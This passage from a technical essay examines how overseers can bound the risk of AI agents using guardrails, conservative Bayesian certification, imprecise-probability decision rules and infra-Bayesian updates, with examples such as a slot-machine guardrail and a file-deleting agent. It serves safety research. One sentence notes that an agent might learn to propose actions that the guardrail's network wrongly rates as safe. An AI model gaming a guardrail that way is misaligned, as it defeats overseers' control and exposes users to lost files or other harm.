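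The bound lets an overseer discard candidates while limiting the chance of discarding the right one. If the user wanted a list, misleading evidence will remove C at most 4.5% of the time. But the overseer has to say how likely a user with each intention would be to send each message. The true theory also needs a positive prior probability, so the coverage assumption is still needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a slot-machine problem with ten arms. The average reward of each arm depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. A *guardrail* blocked any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was too high.

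With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

Much of the caution comes from the number of theories. There are 1,024 possible strings, each with the same prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem promises, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger. An overseer who sees only how often the bound holds on average could miss this.

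Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. A simple theory that wrongly treats harmless actions as harmful may stay plausible no matter how much evidence arrives. In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to propose actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### Certifying a car from partial knowledge

Engineers who assess safety-critical systems already use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines a worst case with partial probabilities. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then looks for the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

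Let X be the unknown probability of a fatal accident per mile. Their rule works as follows:

1. The developers set an engineering goal ε, and the assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets it. This confidence might come from simulations and from checks on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop.
2. The assessor considers every prior that gives X ≤ ε a probability of θ. These priors form a credal set. (The full method also includes a smallest possible accident rate, which doesn't affect the example below.)
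3. The car drives n miles without a fatal accident, and the assessor updates every prior.
4. The assessor accepts the claim that X is at most p if its probability is at least 95% under every updated prior.

If p is higher than ε, the lowest probability in step 4 is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior gives probability θ to an accident rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above p. The car is then either as dangerous as the goal allows or only slightly too dangerous to pass, so an accident-free record is as uninformative as possible.

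American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose the developers aim for a car 100 times safer, but the assessor only has to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident if their prior confidence that the car meets the developers' goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. A classical calculation without a prior, from an earlier RAND study, gives 275 million.

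If the assessor had no prior confidence, θ would be 0 and no number of miles would raise the assessor's confidence, just as evidence never narrows the bare credal sets. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than ε either, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

An overseer could use the same rule for a file-management agent. Suppose the goal is for the agent to destroy wanted files in no more than 1 request in 100,000, and approval requires a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If the overseer is 90% confident before testing that it meets the goal, the agent has to handle about 750 requests without such a loss, compared with about 5,200 if the overseer is 10% confident. The calculation assumes that requests are independent and that neither the agent nor the kind of request changes.

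Developers update agents often, so the last assumption is a serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues study a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident when its developers release a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version must drive another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence, another 170 million. The 170 million is more than the original 69 million because the assessor now relies on a comparison with the old car and has no separate confidence that the new one meets the goal.

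The least favourable prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a claim is generally not the one that gives the highest expected accident rate. An assessor who reuses the first prior to calculate the expected accident rate will get a result that is too optimistic. A certificate should therefore state exactly which quantity it bounds.

Missing details in the records can cause a similar error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor sets a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate but not for each kind of failure, then under one possible prior a good monitor sometimes misses dangers but virtually never raises false alarms. A single false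 alarm is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. The assessor's worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it.

If the records show only that the monitor failed once, the calculation gives a more favourable answer, and a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence. The answer improves only because the assessor knows less about what went wrong, not because the monitor is safer. Salako and Muhammad show that setting a small minimum rate for each kind of failure makes it possible to restore confidence even with full records, though the assessor needs evidence for those minimums. An overseer of a file agent should similarly record whether each failure was an unnecessary question or a lost file.

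### Approving a policy or approving each step

Limiting the risk of each action can still leave a long task very dangerous. In the slot-machine experiment, an agent could take up to 25 actions. If it took all 25 and each had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 93%. An overseer who wants to limit the risk of the whole task has to assess the whole policy.

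With credal sets, approving a policy can differ from approving its steps even when only one action matters. Suppose half of all project folders have a backup elsewhere. Deleting a folder is worth 30 if it has a backup and −10 if it doesn't, while leaving it alone is worth 0. Deletion has an expected value of 10, so an overseer who uses Γ-maximin approves it.

Now suppose each folder has a flag that reads 0 or 1. One of these numbers means that there is a backup, but nobody remembers which, and the overseer has no idea how probable either meaning is. After seeing a 1, the overseer must allow for any probability of a backup from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of deletion is now −10, so the overseer refuses it, as it also does after seeing a 0.

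An overseer who reads the flag therefore always refuses and gets 0, while one who ignores it expects 10. An overseer following Γ-maximin would give up almost 10 points to avoid reading a free flag. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used sequential problems of this kind to argue against the rule.

This can't happen with a single prior. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs who follow plausible decision rules. They note that the result depends on how such a person approaches a series of decisions, which is controversial.

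One solution is to approve a complete policy before anyone reads the flag. Deleting the folder regardless of what the flag reads has an expected value of 10 under either meaning. Deleting it only when the flag reads 1 has an expected value of 15 under one meaning and −5 under the other. The overseer approves the first policy but has to stick to it, because reviewing it again after reading the flag would reverse the decision.

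Applying the floor separately to every combination of intention and circumstances avoids the reversal. Evidence can only rule out some of these combinations, which can't lower a plan's minimum, so a plan that passes will continue to pass. With a floor of 0, the overseer refuses deletion both before and after reading the flag, because there may be no backup. But the overseer never benefits from knowing that half the folders have a backup.

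### Carrying value forward from excluded branches

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the worst-case agent in the earlier trap experiment, instead changes how the overseer updates. In an ordinary update, the overseer discards the cases that the evidence has ruled out and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In an infra-Bayesian update, the overseer doesn't rescale them, and also keeps a number b for the value that the policy would have earned in the excluded cases. The value of an action is then

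min over (m, b) of [ Σ m(o) v(o) + b ],

where m(o) is the unscaled probability of each remaining outcome o, and v(o) is its value if the overseer takes the action.

Suppose the policy is to delete the folder whatever the flag says, and the flag reads 1.

| | 1 means a backup | 1 means no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Value carried over from the case where the flag reads 0 | −5 | 15 |
| Value of deleting now | 15 | −5 |
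| Total if the overseer approves deletion | 10 | 10 |
| Total if the overseer refuses | −5 | 15 |

Approval has a minimum of 10 and refusal a minimum of −5, so the overseer keeps to the policy. This result depends on what the overseer would have done after a 0. If the overseer would have refused, the carried value is 0, approval has a minimum of −5, and refusal is better. The update therefore keeps later decisions consistent with a policy, but the overseer must first choose a good one.

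This consistency makes most sense when the overseer handles many folders whose flags have the same meaning, because gains on some folders make up for losses on others. It is harder to accept for a single folder, because the 15 points in the table come from a case that didn't happen. The user never receives them, and loses the files for good if they have no backup.

The theory also includes guarantees for agents that have to learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent whose models give a set of probability distributions for each action. An adversary can choose a different distribution from the set each time. For example, a household robot might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave.

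Regret has a different benchmark here. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under the true model. Over T rounds, regret is

T × [max over a of f(a)] − expected total reward,

taking the least favourable environment that fits the model. So the agent is compared with the best reward that someone who knew the model could *guarantee*, and not with the best reward that turned out to be possible. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because, in some problems of this type, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

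For tasks that consist of repeated episodes, they prove that regret grows no faster than

H√(S³AT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. With four times as many episodes, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on average regret halves. An earlier bound grew with T to the power of two thirds, so the new one is better over a long enough run. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve the same growth in T.

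The coverage assumption is weaker here than in most learning theory, because a model can be true while leaving much of the world unspecified. But the bound is on the total reward over many episodes, so the agent may do badly in early episodes while it learns. An overseer who can't accept even one lost archive would still need a guaranteed minimum reward for each episode, including the first.
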